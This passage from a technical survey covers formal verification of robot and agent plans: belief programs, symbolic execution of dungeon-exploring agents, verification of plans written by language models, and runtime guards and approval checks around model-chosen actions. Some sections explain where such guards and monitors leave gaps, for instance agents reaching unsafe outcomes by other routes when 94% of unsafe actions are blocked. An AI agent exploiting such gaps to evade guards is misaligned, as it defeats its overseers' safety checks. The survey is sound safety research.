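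A separate model, written for the program verifier Dafny, covers how the agent responds to data from its surroundings. In this model, conditions at a waypoint count as fine if wind speed and radiation are both below 5, and the rover is never at waypoint B while the radiation there is too high. Monitors then check the messages in the running simulation against the model's assumptions. A monitor examines only the current run, so it can detect a false assumption when it matters but can't rule one out in advance.

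Meywerk is right that a claim about physical safety requires an environment model, even if the model is just a few assumptions about sensors. Verifying the agent's choices is more useful for determining who or what was at fault. If the choices pass verification and an accident still happens, the cause must be a false or missing belief, which a soundness assertion can help locate.

### Degrees of belief

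A list of possible rooms doesn't show how likely each one is. If a sensor errs once in a hundred readings, the agent can be certain of almost nothing, so it may have to act on what is probable. Belief programs, such as the one for the robot looking for coffee, allow this because their tests refer to probabilities.

Liu and Lakemeyer (2025), in *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification*, use a simpler version of the coffee robot, with the following program:

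```
while B(position = 2) < 1:
    move east  or  sense coffee
```

B(position = 2) is the probability the robot assigns to being at position 2, where the coffee is. The loop runs until the robot is certain. The word "or" leaves the choice open, and a proof has to cover every way of making it. Each move takes the robot one or two units east with equal probability, and the robot can't tell how far it moved. In this version, the sensor is accurate.

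The robot's beliefs form a distribution *f*, which gives a probability *f*(*u*) for each position *u*. A move changes it to

*f*′(*u*) = ½ *f*(*u* − 1) + ½ *f*(*u* − 2)

and a sensor reading *r* changes it by Bayes' rule to

*f*′(*u*) = *f*(*u*) · P(*r* | *u*) / *η*

where P(*r* | *u*) is the probability of that reading at position *u*, and *η* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the robot is certain at the start that it is at 0, its beliefs develop like this:

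| Event | Belief | B(position = 2) | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 with probability 1 | 0 | continues |
| Move east | 1 or 2, each with probability ½ | ½ | continues |
| Then the sensor finds coffee | 2 with probability 1 | 1 | ends |
| Or the sensor finds none | 1 with probability 1 | 0 | continues |

We can extend soundness to such beliefs by requiring that the agent never give probability 0 to the truth. Liu and Lakemeyer similarly require that the agent's beliefs about how its actions and sensors work match reality. Otherwise, a sensor might return a reading that the agent considers impossible. Then *η* would be 0, and the update would divide by zero.

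But their condition doesn't cover the agent's belief about where it starts. In the example, the robot is certain that it starts at 0, but it may really start at any position up to 0. Suppose it starts at −1 and moves one unit east three times. It is now at 2, and the sensor finds coffee. But the robot believes it is somewhere between 3 and 6, where the sensor never finds coffee.

Soundness in this sense is also a weak requirement. If there is a pit directly ahead and a robot gives it a probability of one in a million, the robot has not ruled out the truth, but it will probably keep walking. Graded beliefs are a good guide only if the probabilities are about right.

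The 2022 version of Liu and Lakemeyer's work still allowed the agent's beliefs to differ from reality. In its example, a robot initially gives positions 0 and 1 equal probability, and a move either takes it one unit east or leaves it where it is. Suppose it starts at 0, moves one unit, and gets a false positive reading at 1 from a sensor it wrongly trusts. Before the reading, it gave position 2 a probability of ¼. Afterward, it is certain that it is at position 2, though it is actually at position 1. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

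### Properties with two kinds of probability

The properties for belief programs come from a variant of PCTL, short for Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic. It extends temporal logic with an operator P for the probability of a run. Two examples for the simpler robot are:

- P≥0.5 [F≤2 B(position = 2) = 1]: with probability at least one half, the robot becomes certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee.
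- P=1 [F B(position = 2) = 1]: the robot almost certainly becomes certain of this at some point.

F stands for "eventually", and F≤2 for "within two steps". A further operator, G, stands for "always".

The formulas contain two different probabilities. B measures the agent's confidence, while P measures how often something happens in the real world. In the false positive above, B is 1 in a run whose probability is 0.05. Liu and Lakemeyer cite a result that neither operator can replace the other.

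A formula has to hold for every permitted starting point and for every strategy the robot could use to resolve the "or". The strategy may depend only on what the robot has observed. If two histories differ only in how far its moves took it, they look the same to the robot, so it has to make the same choice in both. We needed the same grouping of paths for *K*.

Neither property holds. If the robot starts at 0, moves once and then senses, it becomes certain with probability exactly one half. But it may instead move twice, or sense before it moves, and then it can't be certain after two steps. The second property fails because the robot may sense forever without moving.

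Both properties describe whether the robot becomes certain, not whether it reaches the coffee. Liu and Lakemeyer allow only statements about beliefs in this position because they want to know what the robot can achieve from its own perspective. They mention statements about the physical world as an alternative. The distinction between the two safety claims therefore also applies to these probabilistic properties.

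### What an algorithm can decide

As with unrestricted plan code, no algorithm can verify every belief program. The surprising part is how little it takes. Liu and Lakemeyer looked at how the probabilities and effects of actions may depend on the current situation:

| Probability of each outcome | Effect of each outcome | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|---|
| may depend on the situation | always the same | no |
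| always the same | may depend on the situation, in a limited way | no |
| always the same | always the same | unknown |

The second row doesn't even allow sensors, since a sensor whose readings are equally likely everywhere would be useless.

The proof for the first row uses probabilistic automata, which have finitely many states, some of them accepting. An automaton reads a sequence of letters, and each letter moves it to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. No algorithm can decide, for every automaton and threshold *ξ*, whether some sequence of letters leads to an accepting state with probability at least *ξ*.

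A belief program can imitate any such automaton. It has one action for each letter, and a single variable for the current state, which the agent can't observe. The program is one loop:

```
while B(state is accepting) < ξ:
    perform any of the actions
```

After each action, the agent's belief about the state equals the automaton's distribution over its states. The belief stays below *ξ* forever, whatever the agent does, if and only if no sequence of letters reaches the threshold. A verifier that could always decide this property would therefore solve the automata problem.

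The program here is trivial and the world has finitely many states, but the agent can hold infinitely many different distributions over those states, and the program's test depends on which one it holds. For ordinary plan code, the obstacle is instead that the plan can carry out an arbitrary computation.

For the second row, Liu and Lakemeyer make the effect of an action, rather than the probability, depend on the situation. An action is always the same coin toss, but the result changes the state only if the automaton is already in the right state.

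The problem becomes decidable if the property limits the number of steps, as F≤2 does, and has no P inside another P. Then only finitely many sequences of actions matter. There may still be infinitely many starting points, so the method groups them by which of the relevant conditions hold after each of these sequences. For the coffee robot and two steps, the starting positions fall into three groups: 0, −1, and everything below −1. Existing tools for probabilistic systems can then check each group separately.

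Lang and Zanuttini obtained a similar result in 2015 for simpler belief programs, in which the agent's beliefs concern only true-or-false facts. According to Liu and Lakemeyer, verification for these programs is decidable for a limited number of steps and reduces to ordinary model checking. The later framework also covers programs that test beliefs about beliefs, and worlds that the modeller knows only partly, such as one where "the robot starts somewhere up to 0".

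### Working backwards from a belief

The decidability result doesn't provide a practical tool. *Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for checking one kind of property, that the probability of reaching a given belief is at most *τ* even if the agent uses the best possible strategy.

Symbolic execution follows the program forwards, whereas this algorithm starts from the goal and works backwards, one action at a time. It keeps a set of tables, each listing logical conditions and the probability of reaching the goal if they hold. The first table has a single entry, which assigns probability 1 to the condition that the agent already holds the belief. To go back one step, the algorithm works out what must be true before an action for the old conditions to be true after it, and multiplies by the probability of each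 outcome. The formulas cover infinitely many starting positions at once.

In their example, a move takes the coffee robot one unit with probability 0.8 and two units with probability 0.2. The sensor is accurate, and the robot again believes that it starts at 0. The question is whether its chance of becoming certain that it has reached the coffee is at most 0.1:

- With no steps, the chance is 0, because the robot is certain that it is at 0.
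- With one step, it is still 0. A move leaves the robot unsure, and sensing finds nothing at the start.
- With two steps, the robot can move and then sense. If it really starts at 0, it reaches the coffee with probability 0.2 and the sensor confirms it.

Since 0.2 is more than 0.1, the algorithm reports that the bound is false and stops. It cannot confirm a bound, so if this one were true, it would add steps until it reached a limit set by the user and then return "unknown".

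Liu and colleagues tested two versions on a laptop processor with 8 GB of memory. One version applies simplifications to keep the number of tables small:

| Steps | Tables, basic version | Time | Tables, simplified version | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.03 s | 2 | 0.02 s |
| 2 | 6 | 0.04 s | 6 | 6 s |
| 3 | 42 | 0.05 s | 22 | 42 s |
| 4 | 1,806 | 0.5 s | 132 | 328 s |
| 5 | out of memory | | out of memory | |

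(The column labels in the published results appear to be swapped. The figures here follow the description in the text, according to which the simplifications save tables but cost time.)

In the basic version, if there are *v* tables for some number of steps, there are *v*² + *v* for one step more. The robot can begin with a move and continue with any of the *v* strategies for the remaining steps. Or it can begin by sensing, and then choose one of the *v* strategies for a positive reading and one for a negative reading, which gives *v*² combinations. For five steps, there are 3,263,442 tables.

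The example, a robot with two actions on a straight line, is very small, so the method is far from handling a household plan. Liu and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

### What plain symbolic execution can't express

Symbolic execution can still do part of this work. A plan can store its probabilities as ordinary numbers and update them with ordinary code. The test B(position = 2) < 1 is then a normal branch. If the mock uses symbols for the outcome of each move and each reading, an engine such as SEECER can check an assertion like

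B(position = 2) = 1 ⇒ position = 2

For the robot that trusts its faulty sensor too much, this fails, and the counterexample is the false positive at position 1.

However, the engine would not report that this happens with probability 0.05. A path condition determines only whether a path is possible, not how probable it is. For a limited number of steps, someone could calculate each path's probability after the search and add up the probabilities of the paths that end in a mistake, but no assertion can refer to that total. Limiting the number of misreadings, as in the dungeon, is a crude substitute that excludes the improbable cases by assumption.

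The engine also cannot check an "eventually" property without a limit on the number of steps. If the coffee robot keeps sensing and never moves, it never becomes certain, but the property has not definitely failed at any point in the run. The engine can only check that the robot becomes certain within a fixed number of actions, which is a stronger requirement.

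## Plans and perception produced by learned models

People wrote the plans discussed so far, and a few formulas could describe what each sensor reports. Many newer robots get their programs from a large language model, a neural network trained on text, and their facts about the room from networks that interpret camera images. These networks are far too large to execute symbolically alongside a plan. How much an engine can still enumerate depends on what the learned model does:

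| Role of the learned model | What the engine can enumerate | How the model's output appears |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the plan before the run | Every path of the plan | As ordinary code |
| Answers a perception query inside the plan | Every path, for every answer allowed | As a symbol, either free or restricted by a contract |
| Picks each action during the run | Every path of the program around the model | As a free symbol |

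### Programs written by a language model

SEECER executes bytecode, so it works the same way whoever wrote the source. If a language model produces the three-line dungeon fragment, the solver still finds the pit north of the entrance. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) traces the generation of robot programs back to a system called Code as Policies. The language model receives a list of perception and control functions and returns a program that calls them.

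Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, verified such programs by model checking. Some of their robot's functions return a truth value, such as `pedestrian_observed()`, and others make the robot act, such as `stop()`. A parser turns the generated program into a syntax tree, and fixed rules turn the tree into a finite automaton, a diagram of states and labelled transitions. The model checker NuSMV then examines every run the automaton allows. One of their rules is

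G(pedestrian → X ¬publish_velocity)

where X means "in the next step". After seeing a pedestrian, the robot must not send a driving command in the next step.

One program that GPT-4o-mini generated for turning right at an intersection stops for a pedestrian and then drives on without looking again. NuSMV found a run in which another pedestrian arrives after the stop. In a second task, a robot fetches a backpack and may ask for help only if a person and the backpack are both in the room. One generated program asks a person, gets a "no", and asks the next person without checking that the backpack is still there, even though the first person may have taken it.

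Both counterexamples depend on a percept that changes between steps, which the model of the surroundings allows because any combination of percepts can follow any other. This suits pedestrians, who come and go, but pits never move. Like properties of an agent's beliefs, the rules refer only to what the robot's functions return, so a verified program may drive into a pedestrian that `pedestrian_observed()` fails to detect.

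Yang and colleagues also state a theorem about running verified programs one after another, but it holds only for some safety rules. According to the theorem, the whole sequence satisfies a rule if each program does and the step from one program to the next can't break it. This is true of the pedestrian rule, which only relates one step to the next, but not of a rule such as "the agent shoots at most once". Two programs that each walk, shoot and walk both obey this rule, and so does the step between them, but together they shoot twice. The published proof doesn't account for violations that are spread over both programs.

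Fine-tuning the language model (training it further) on 100 programs that had passed the check raised the probability of satisfying the driving rules by over 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent, although putting a single example in the prompt worked equally well. On other robots and tasks, the improvement averaged 30 percent. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) extends the idea by first training the model on verified plans and then rewarding it according to the verifier's results. Training reduces the number of rejected plans but doesn't guarantee that a new plan is safe, so each one must still be checked.

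*EvoPlan* (2026) checks a generated plan's logic and movements before the robot starts, then monitors the movements during the run. *RoboCritics* (2026) runs the generated program and analyses the resulting trajectory for problems such as collisions, so it covers only the runs it has checked.

No published work appears to have used a symbolic execution engine to prove a generated agent plan safe on every path. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and asked about four verification methods: model checking, static analysis, theorem proving and checks assisted by language models.

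*Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi et al., 2025) presents NeSyRo, the closest match to this topic. NeSyRo is designed for robots that can't see everything they need to know. A language model writes a specification of the task and then a program, and an SMT solver checks the program against the specification. If the check fails, the model revises the program.

NeSyRo then goes through the program action by action. It multiplies a language model's confidence in each action by 1 if the action is possible according to a planner, given the observations so far, and by 0 otherwise. If the result is too low, NeSyRo generates a short extra program to find the missing fact, for instance by checking whether a drawer is open. Its success rate was 46.2% higher than that of Code as Policies.

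However, Ahn and colleagues do not describe enumerating the program's paths. The specification and the program also come from the same model, so both may contain the same misunderstanding.

### Who supplies the environment model

A proof about a generated plan still needs the rules of the world and the assertions. A language model could write these too, but it may get their meaning wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from plain language into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. They rate the evidence for most of their main findings as very weak, so this range may not apply elsewhere.

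Results can be better in a narrow domain when the prompt includes worked examples. In *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (2025), a language model described the facts and actions correctly in all five cases of a construction task, but in only three of five for a robot with grippers. In both failures, it wrote `ball3` instead of `ball3_position`. A consistency checker can catch a wrong name like this, but not a forgotten effect, such as wheels carrying dirt into the next room. The review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) mentions a study in which researchers corrected the generated models by hand before using them for any checks.

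*Symbolic Execution in Practice* discusses having the engine query a language model during the search to predict what an unmodelled function would do, but warns that the answers are probabilistic. In the dungeon, the model might predict on one path that killing the Wumpus removes the stench, and on another that it doesn't. The paths would then describe different worlds, so their results could not be combined into a proof. It is safer to have the model write the rules down once, so that a person can inspect them and every path uses the same ones.

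### Predicting the model checker's verdict

Few robot owners can write temporal logic, so in *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) tried to predict NuSMV's verdict for rules in plain English. A language model called the interpreter takes a program and a rule, judges whether the program complies, and explains why. A small network with 197,000 parameters then uses the program and the explanation to estimate whether the interpreter is right. If the interpreter's verdict seems wrong, RepV reverses it.

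The small network was trained on 400 generated programs, each of which NuSMV had checked against the formal version of one of 15 rules. Another 400 examples were used to calibrate the probability that RepV attaches to each verdict. In one test, the interpreter wrongly decided that a program broke the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". RepV judged that the program complied, with an estimated probability of 97.1%, and NuSMV confirmed this.

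RepV was tested on 40 programs against five rules on each of four platforms. It agreed with NuSMV in at least 95% of cases for a driving simulator and a wheeled robot with the same functions, and in at least 90% for a legged robot and a drone.

Up to one verdict in ten may be wrong on a new platform, so these figures don't amount to a proof. The estimated probabilities also hold only if new cases resemble the calibration examples. In this work, a plan counts as "safe" if the interpreter's verdict matches NuSMV's, even if both find that the plan breaks the rule.

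RepV saves the user from writing a formula for each new rule, though someone had to write 15 formulas to train it. It takes more computing time than NuSMV, about 2.5 seconds per program compared with less than 0.1 seconds.

### Perception contracts

Nobody can write a formula over pixels for "this image shows a pedestrian", although a person can write one for a breeze. *Generate and Verify* (2020) states more generally that most desirable properties of perception networks can't be formally specified. A verifier can instead describe which answers the network may give and check the plan against all of them.

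The simplest description of the network allows every answer, so the mock returns a free symbol, as it did for unrestricted misreadings. This is enough to prove a plan safe if the network only chooses between two empty spots on a table, but not if it has to detect pits.

To prove more, the modeller needs a perception contract. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), a function *M* replaces the camera and the network. For a true state *x* and conditions *e*, such as the lighting, *M*(*x*, *e*) is a set of values, and the controller may receive any of them. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which applies the idea to aircraft that land by camera, requires two things of a contract:

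- The network's real answer always lies in the set, for all the states and conditions considered.
- The system satisfies its safety requirement if it receives arbitrary values from the set.

If both conditions are true, the real system also satisfies the requirement. A larger set makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

The contract has to cover every state the system can reach, but those states depend on the network, so the problem seems circular. *Refining Perception Contracts* avoids this by starting with a very crude overestimate of the reachable states.

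In symbolic execution, a contract becomes an assumption about a new symbol. Suppose, in an invented example, that a network detects breezes by watching a ribbon through a camera, and that it never misses one if the dungeon is lit. The mock creates a Boolean *r* for each query and assumes

(*lit* ∧ *B*) ⇒ *r*

where *B* is the formula for a real breeze. The contract allows false alarms, which the earlier plan for the two by two dungeon tolerates. The query for its first step north is

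*A* ∧ ((*lit* ∧ *B*₁) ⇒ *r*₁) ∧ ¬*r*₁ ∧ *x* = 0 ∧ *y* = 1

This is satisfiable, but only if *lit* is false. From the counterexample, the programmer can see that the plan needs either a lamp or a light meter, so that the agent returns home when the meter detects darkness.

Someone still has to show that the network satisfies the contract. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, which let them prove, for example, that the car stays in its lane. But the data supports the contract only for images like those in the sample, so the network could violate it on an unusual image.

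*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces perception with a learned model that produces observations from the true state and random inputs. The verifier divides the possible starting states into cells and simulates many samples from each to look for violations. It also calculates bounds on all the observations the model can produce, the controller's responses to them, and the states that follow. *Generate and Verify* used a similar image generator, which can turn a failed proof into a picture of the scene that caused it. Both methods cover all the observations their learned models can produce, but these may leave out something that a real camera sees.

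### Probabilities from a vision-language model

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text and assigns a probability to each possible next word of its answer. In *Robust Visual Planning under Partial Observability and Perceptual Uncertainty*, Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) use these probabilities to work out which states of the world a plan should cover.

Their system, RoVLaP, asks GPT-4.1 a separate question about each fact in the planner's description, such as "Is the cabinet currently open?" It reads off the probabilities of the answers "true", "false" and "null", where "null" means that the image doesn't contain enough evidence. If "null" is the most likely answer, the fact gets probability 0.5. Otherwise, its probability is

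*p* = *p*(true) / (*p*(true) + *p*(false))

RoVLaP combines the answers from successive images by multiplying their odds. Starting from an even chance, one answer of 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1, and a second gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. It then multiplies the probabilities of the individual facts to get a probability for each complete state, and discards states that the rules exclude. It collects the most likely states until their probabilities add up to at least a threshold *θ*, and a planner searches for a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal from all of them.

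In one of RoVLaP's two household examples, a robot has to put a bowl in the sink, but the bowl is in a closed cabinet. When a system has the model write the plan directly, the robot goes straight to the bowl and can't grasp it. RoVLaP also considers states in which the bowl is in the cabinet, so its plan opens the cabinet first.

A symbolic execution engine would treat the collected states as an assumption about the initial configuration. It could then check a plan with branches over the same states. Unlike a belief program, such a plan needn't test probabilities.

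Azran and colleagues prove that the collection includes the true state if the errors in all the individual facts add up to less than *θ*. If *θ* is 0.9 and the model gives each fact's true value a probability of 0.95, each error is 0.05. The guarantee then applies to ten facts, whose errors add up to 0.5, but not to twenty, whose errors add up to 1.0. A kitchen can easily have more than twenty relevant facts.

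RoVLaP is also proven to eventually find a plan that works from the true state, assuming that every fact is visible often enough and that, whenever the model can judge a fact, it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one by a fixed margin. The second assumption fails in another example, where a radio behind the gripper makes the model believe that the robot is already holding a book. If later images show the same misleading view, multiplying the odds strengthens the false belief.

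There is little evidence that RoVLaP works in practice, since the paper describes the two examples and reports no success rates. The printed plan for the book also seems to be missing a step. The robot goes to the book, grasps it and places it on the shelf without first going to the shelf, which has to be within reach.

### A model that picks every action

Some agents have no plan in advance. Instead, a program repeatedly describes the situation to a model and carries out the action the model outputs. The symbolic execution engine can't enumerate the ways the model might arrive at an action, but it can treat the action as an unconstrained symbolic value and enumerate what the program does with it.

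The two by two dungeon shows how far this can go. (This example is invented and doesn't come from any of the works cited.) As before, there is one pit, which is not at the entrance, and the breeze sensor is perfect. The program below lets a model steer the agent, but a guard permits a move into an unvisited room only if the agent perceives no breeze:

```
visited = {(0,0)}
repeat:
    b = breeze
    choice = ask the model
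    if choice is "climb" and the agent is in (0,0):
        climb out and stop
    if choice is a direction:
        target = next room in that direction
        if target is in the grid and (target is in visited or not b):
            walk to target
            add target to visited
```

The mock for "ask the model" returns a new symbolic integer *c* each time. Four values stand for the directions and one for climbing out, and the program ignores all others. If the model chooses north at the entrance, the safety query is

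*A* ∧ *c*₁ = north ∧ ¬*B*₁ ∧ *x* = 0 ∧ *y* = 1

This is unsatisfiable because a pit in (0,1) would cause a breeze at the entrance. The query for east is unsatisfiable for the same reason, and south and west lead out of the grid. The contradiction doesn't involve *c*₁, so the reason for the model's choice doesn't matter.

If there is a breeze at the entrance, the guard blocks both moves and the agent can only climb out. If there is none, the pit is in (1,1). The agent can visit (0,1) and (1,0), but it perceives a breeze in each, so the guard keeps it out of (1,1).

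The loop may run forever, and ten choices among four directions already give more than a million sequences. But until the agent leaves, only nine combinations of breeze at the entrance, current room and visited rooms can occur, so state caching would keep the search small. A loop invariant proves the same thing for any number of choices and a grid of any size:

*The agent is in a visited room, and no visited room contains a pit.*

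The proof shows that no room the agent has visited contains a pit. This is true at the start, and returning to a visited room keeps it true. Entering a new room also keeps it true, because the agent does so only from a room without a breeze, and no neighbour of such a room contains a pit. The proof therefore covers every choice the model could make, including choices influenced by an attacker.

The proof would fail if the programmer mistakenly moved the line `b = breeze` above the loop, because the agent would then perceive only once, at the entrance. The solver would return a dungeon with the pit in (1,1), together with the choices "north" and "east".

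The guard also depends on where its input comes from. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy function and the conditions it must meet, and the program verifier Nagini proves that the function meets them. During the run, the function checks each action the agent proposes, but a language model also extracts the function's arguments from the agent's data. In the dungeon, this would be like asking a model whether there is a breeze. Without a contract on the model's answer, *b* becomes a free symbol, and the agent can walk north into the pit.

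It also matters where the program calls the guard. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, notes that checks inside generated code run only where the planner put them. Its own verifier runs before every on-screen action that changes something. An email sent directly through a mail service changes nothing on the screen, so it needs a separate safeguard. The verifier works by prompting a model, so its verdicts are also learned answers. *LabGuard* (2026) instead has a model translate written laboratory rules into executable checks, which pass, modify or block each action that the robot's controller proposes during the run.

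*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) analyses the program around the model before it runs. Many software agents follow a workflow graph, whose nodes are model calls, tools and requests for human approval. Agentproof extracts this graph from four common frameworks and combines it with an automaton for each rule, such as "a human must approve before the agent deletes anything". It then searches all paths through the graph, regardless of what the model outputs. It took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

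They tested it on 18 workflows they had built themselves. It found structural defects, such as dead ends, in 27%, and 55% violated a rule requiring human approval. These figures don't show how common such defects are in real systems. The basic approval check is weak because it only requires an approval node somewhere in the graph. An optional version checks that every path to a sensitive tool passes through an approval node.

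*Lean4Agent* (2026) proves more about a workflow by making a stronger assumption about the model. It assumes that if a step's preconditions are true, the model can produce a result that satisfies the step's postconditions. This assumption is a contract like those for perception, but it covers a whole piece of work, so it is much harder to test than a contract for a yes-or-no answer about a breeze.

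Guards can also leave an agent unable to do its job. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools. Even with 94% of unsafe actions blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. The dungeon guard closes every route into a pit, but it doesn't prevent dangers that no assertion covers, and it can't make the model find the gold or leave the dungeon.

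## What a proof over all initial configurations establishes

The guarded agent stays out of the pit whatever the language model chooses, but only if the dungeon works exactly as the program describes. Every proof SEECER produces has limits of this kind, and writing out the full claim makes them easier to find.

### The exact claim

An initial configuration doesn't always settle what happens next. A grasp may fail, a sensor may miss a breeze, or a language model may pick any of four directions. Let us call these the free choices. An initial configuration and a value for each free choice together determine exactly one run of the plan. If SEECER explores every path without finding a counterexample, it has proved the following:

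*For every initial configuration and all values of the free choices, the plan's run in the model violates no assertion, unless it has already violated an assumption.*

The Column-wise Plan on a 10 × 10 grid with one pit has no free choices, so the claim for that case covers 941,094 runs, one for each arrangement of the dungeon.

The clause about assumptions is necessary because a modeller can write `assume` anywhere in the program, including the mock. If a run violates an assumption halfway through, the claim does not cover what happens to the agent after that point.

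### Why exploring every path proves it

For every permitted configuration, the tree contains a path that matches its ordinary run. At the start, the path condition is "true", which the configuration satisfies. When a state splits on a condition *c*, the configuration satisfies either *c* or ¬*c*, so it satisfies the path condition of exactly one copy. If the engine follows only one direction, the solver has shown that no configuration that reaches that state goes the other way.

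Suppose the run reaches an assertion *a*. The solver has shown that *pc* ∧ ¬*a* is unsatisfiable, and our configuration satisfies *pc*, so *a* is true in this run. The same argument works for every other assertion on the path and for every other configuration. On a 3 × 3 grid with one pit, for example, the 13 paths of the Slalom Plan together cover all 336 arrangements. If the engine had left one path unfinished, the claim would be unproven for the arrangements on that path.

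The argument also requires that executing an instruction on symbols matches executing it on ordinary values. Voogd, Johnsen and colleagues (2026), in *Correct and Complete Symbolic Execution for Free*, split this requirement into two properties:

- Symbolic execution is complete if every ordinary run has a matching symbolic path, and the run's starting values satisfy the path condition.
- It is correct if every symbolic path matches the ordinary run from any starting values that satisfy its path condition.

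A proof needs completeness, because a run without a matching path would go unchecked. A counterexample needs correctness, because otherwise it may describe something that never happens. (As Voogd and colleagues note, program analysts use the same two words differently: for them, correctness is about coverage and completeness about precision.)

Engineers usually write the ordinary and the symbolic rules of a language separately and then have to prove that they match. Voogd and colleagues devised a format in which one set of rules generates both. For an assignment such as x := e, the ordinary version stores the value of *e*, and the symbolic version stores *e* as a formula. They prove that the two versions match for any language whose rules fit the format. Their running example is a toy language with assignments, branches and loops. The Bremen group wrote SEECER's interpreter for CLisp bytecode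 by hand, and Meywerk's dissertation contains no such proof for it.

### Larger worlds than the one checked

A proof for the 10 × 10 grid doesn't cover the 11 × 11 grid, even if the plan has passed on every size from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10.

The following invented plan fails on that step. The agent explores the columns from west to east, and whenever it perceives no breeze in a room, the plan marks the room to the east as safe. It stores the mark for room (*x*, *y*) under the number 10*x* + *y*. Every room has its own number on a grid with at most ten rooms per side, but on an 11 × 11 grid, (1,10) and (2,0) both have the number 20. Suppose the pit is in (2,0). At the top of the first column, in (0,10), the agent perceives no breeze, so the plan marks number 20 as safe, which covers both (1,10) and (2,0). When the agent later stands in (1,0), number 20 is marked as safe, so the plan sends it east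 into the pit.

People who use small bounds usually argue that bugs which appear only on larger inputs are rare. *Verifying a Sparse Matrix Algorithm Using Symbolic Execution* (2025) relies on the hypothesis that almost all bugs show up on small inputs if the system has suitable parameters.

Some evidence on this comes from ordinary software. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) studied bounded model checking, which searches for errors within fixed limits, such as a maximum number of loop iterations. They wrote 73 "unit proofs" for parts of four operating systems for embedded devices. A unit proof checks a small group of functions and replaces everything outside it with hand-written models, much as the mock replaces `perform`. They then put 89 known memory bugs back into the code. The unit proofs found 66, and larger bounds revealed another 8. Of the remaining 15,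 the checker missed 10 because it ran out of memory.

About one in nine of the bugs found needed larger bounds. The proportion may be quite different for robot plans, but it is high enough that finding no bug up to size ten shouldn't be taken to mean there isn't one.

### Assumptions that remove the failures

Whether an assumption is reasonable depends on the world the plan runs in. Assuming that no two objects are in the same place is harmless for pits, but in a kitchen it excludes bowls stacked inside each other, as many people store them. A plan verified under this assumption may still pull the lower bowl out from under the upper one.

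The way people arrive at assumptions adds to the risk. Amusuo and colleagues started with few restrictions and refined their models whenever the checker reported an error that came from an unknown part of the system instead of a real bug. Robot modellers do much the same when they remove false alarms. This works if someone checks each new restriction against the real system. Otherwise, a restriction added to stop false alarms may also exclude a real failure.

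If the assumptions contradict each other, such as by requiring ten pits in nine rooms, no initial configuration satisfies them and the proof holds trivially. An always-false assertion placed directly after the assumptions detects this, because it passes only when no configuration satisfies them.

That test doesn't catch an assumption that removes only some of the configurations, later in the run. To see how this can happen, take the two by two dungeon and the faulty plan with the inverted first test, in which the agent climbs out if there is no breeze and walks north if there is one. Suppose the modeller adds a variable `alive` to the mock:

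```
after walking:   alive = alive and not (agent is in the pit's room)
perceiving:      assume(alive)
                 return breeze
end of plan:     assert(alive)
```

The assumption looks sensible, since a dead agent can't perceive anything. But it has the following effect:

| Pit | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | perceives no breeze and climbs out | assertion holds |
| (1,0) | perceives a breeze, walks north, perceives nothing, walks east | assertion holds |
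| (0,1) | perceives a breeze, walks north into the pit, tries to perceive | assumption fails, so the run no longer counts |

SEECER would report a proof for a plan that kills the agent in one of three dungeons. No path disappears, because the path on which the agent walks north is still feasible with the pit in (1,0). An always-false assertion placed after the initial assumptions or at the end of the plan fails, as it should. Line coverage also looks normal.

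One more query after the search would find the missing dungeon. If the model has no free choices and the finished paths have the conditions *pc*₁ to *pc*ₙ, the modeller can ask the solver to satisfy

*A* ∧ ¬(*pc*₁ ∨ … ∨ *pc*ₙ)

where *A* stands for the initial assumptions. In the example, the solver returns the pit in (0,1). If the query is unsatisfiable, no configuration has got lost along the way. (The dungeon example and this check don't come from the Bremen papers.)

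### Percepts that arrive on time, in a world that waits

The mock for the dungeon returns percepts that are always true, and it returns them instantly. Adding misreadings to the model, as with the missed breezes, removes only the first of these idealisations. A real camera image may be half a second old. Suppose the agent walks from (0,0) to (1,0) and checks for a breeze, but the sensor returns a reading it took before the step. The reading correctly showed no breeze in (0,0), but the plan stores it as a fact about (1,0) and sends the agent on to (2,0), where the pit is.

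The modelled world also stays still unless the agent changes it. Meywerk notes that the environments in the Bremen experiments have a single actor. In the Discrete Event Calculus versions, this follows from circumscription, which limits events to those the plan performs. The Shopping plan, for instance, works out the next free spot on the table from the objects it has put down so far. If a customer has put a bottle there, the robot sets a box down on top of it. The proof that no two objects ever share a place doesn't rule this out, because it covers only runs in which nobody else touches the table.

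Meywerk suggests that free choices could represent other actors, at least in part. In the dungeon, the modeller could let the Wumpus move by one room after each of the agent's actions. But then the absence of a stench would no longer show that the next room is safe to enter. If the agent is at the entrance and the Wumpus is in (0,2), the agent perceives no stench. The Wumpus can then move to (0,1), and the agent walks north into it. Any plan that explores by smell alone would fail the check.

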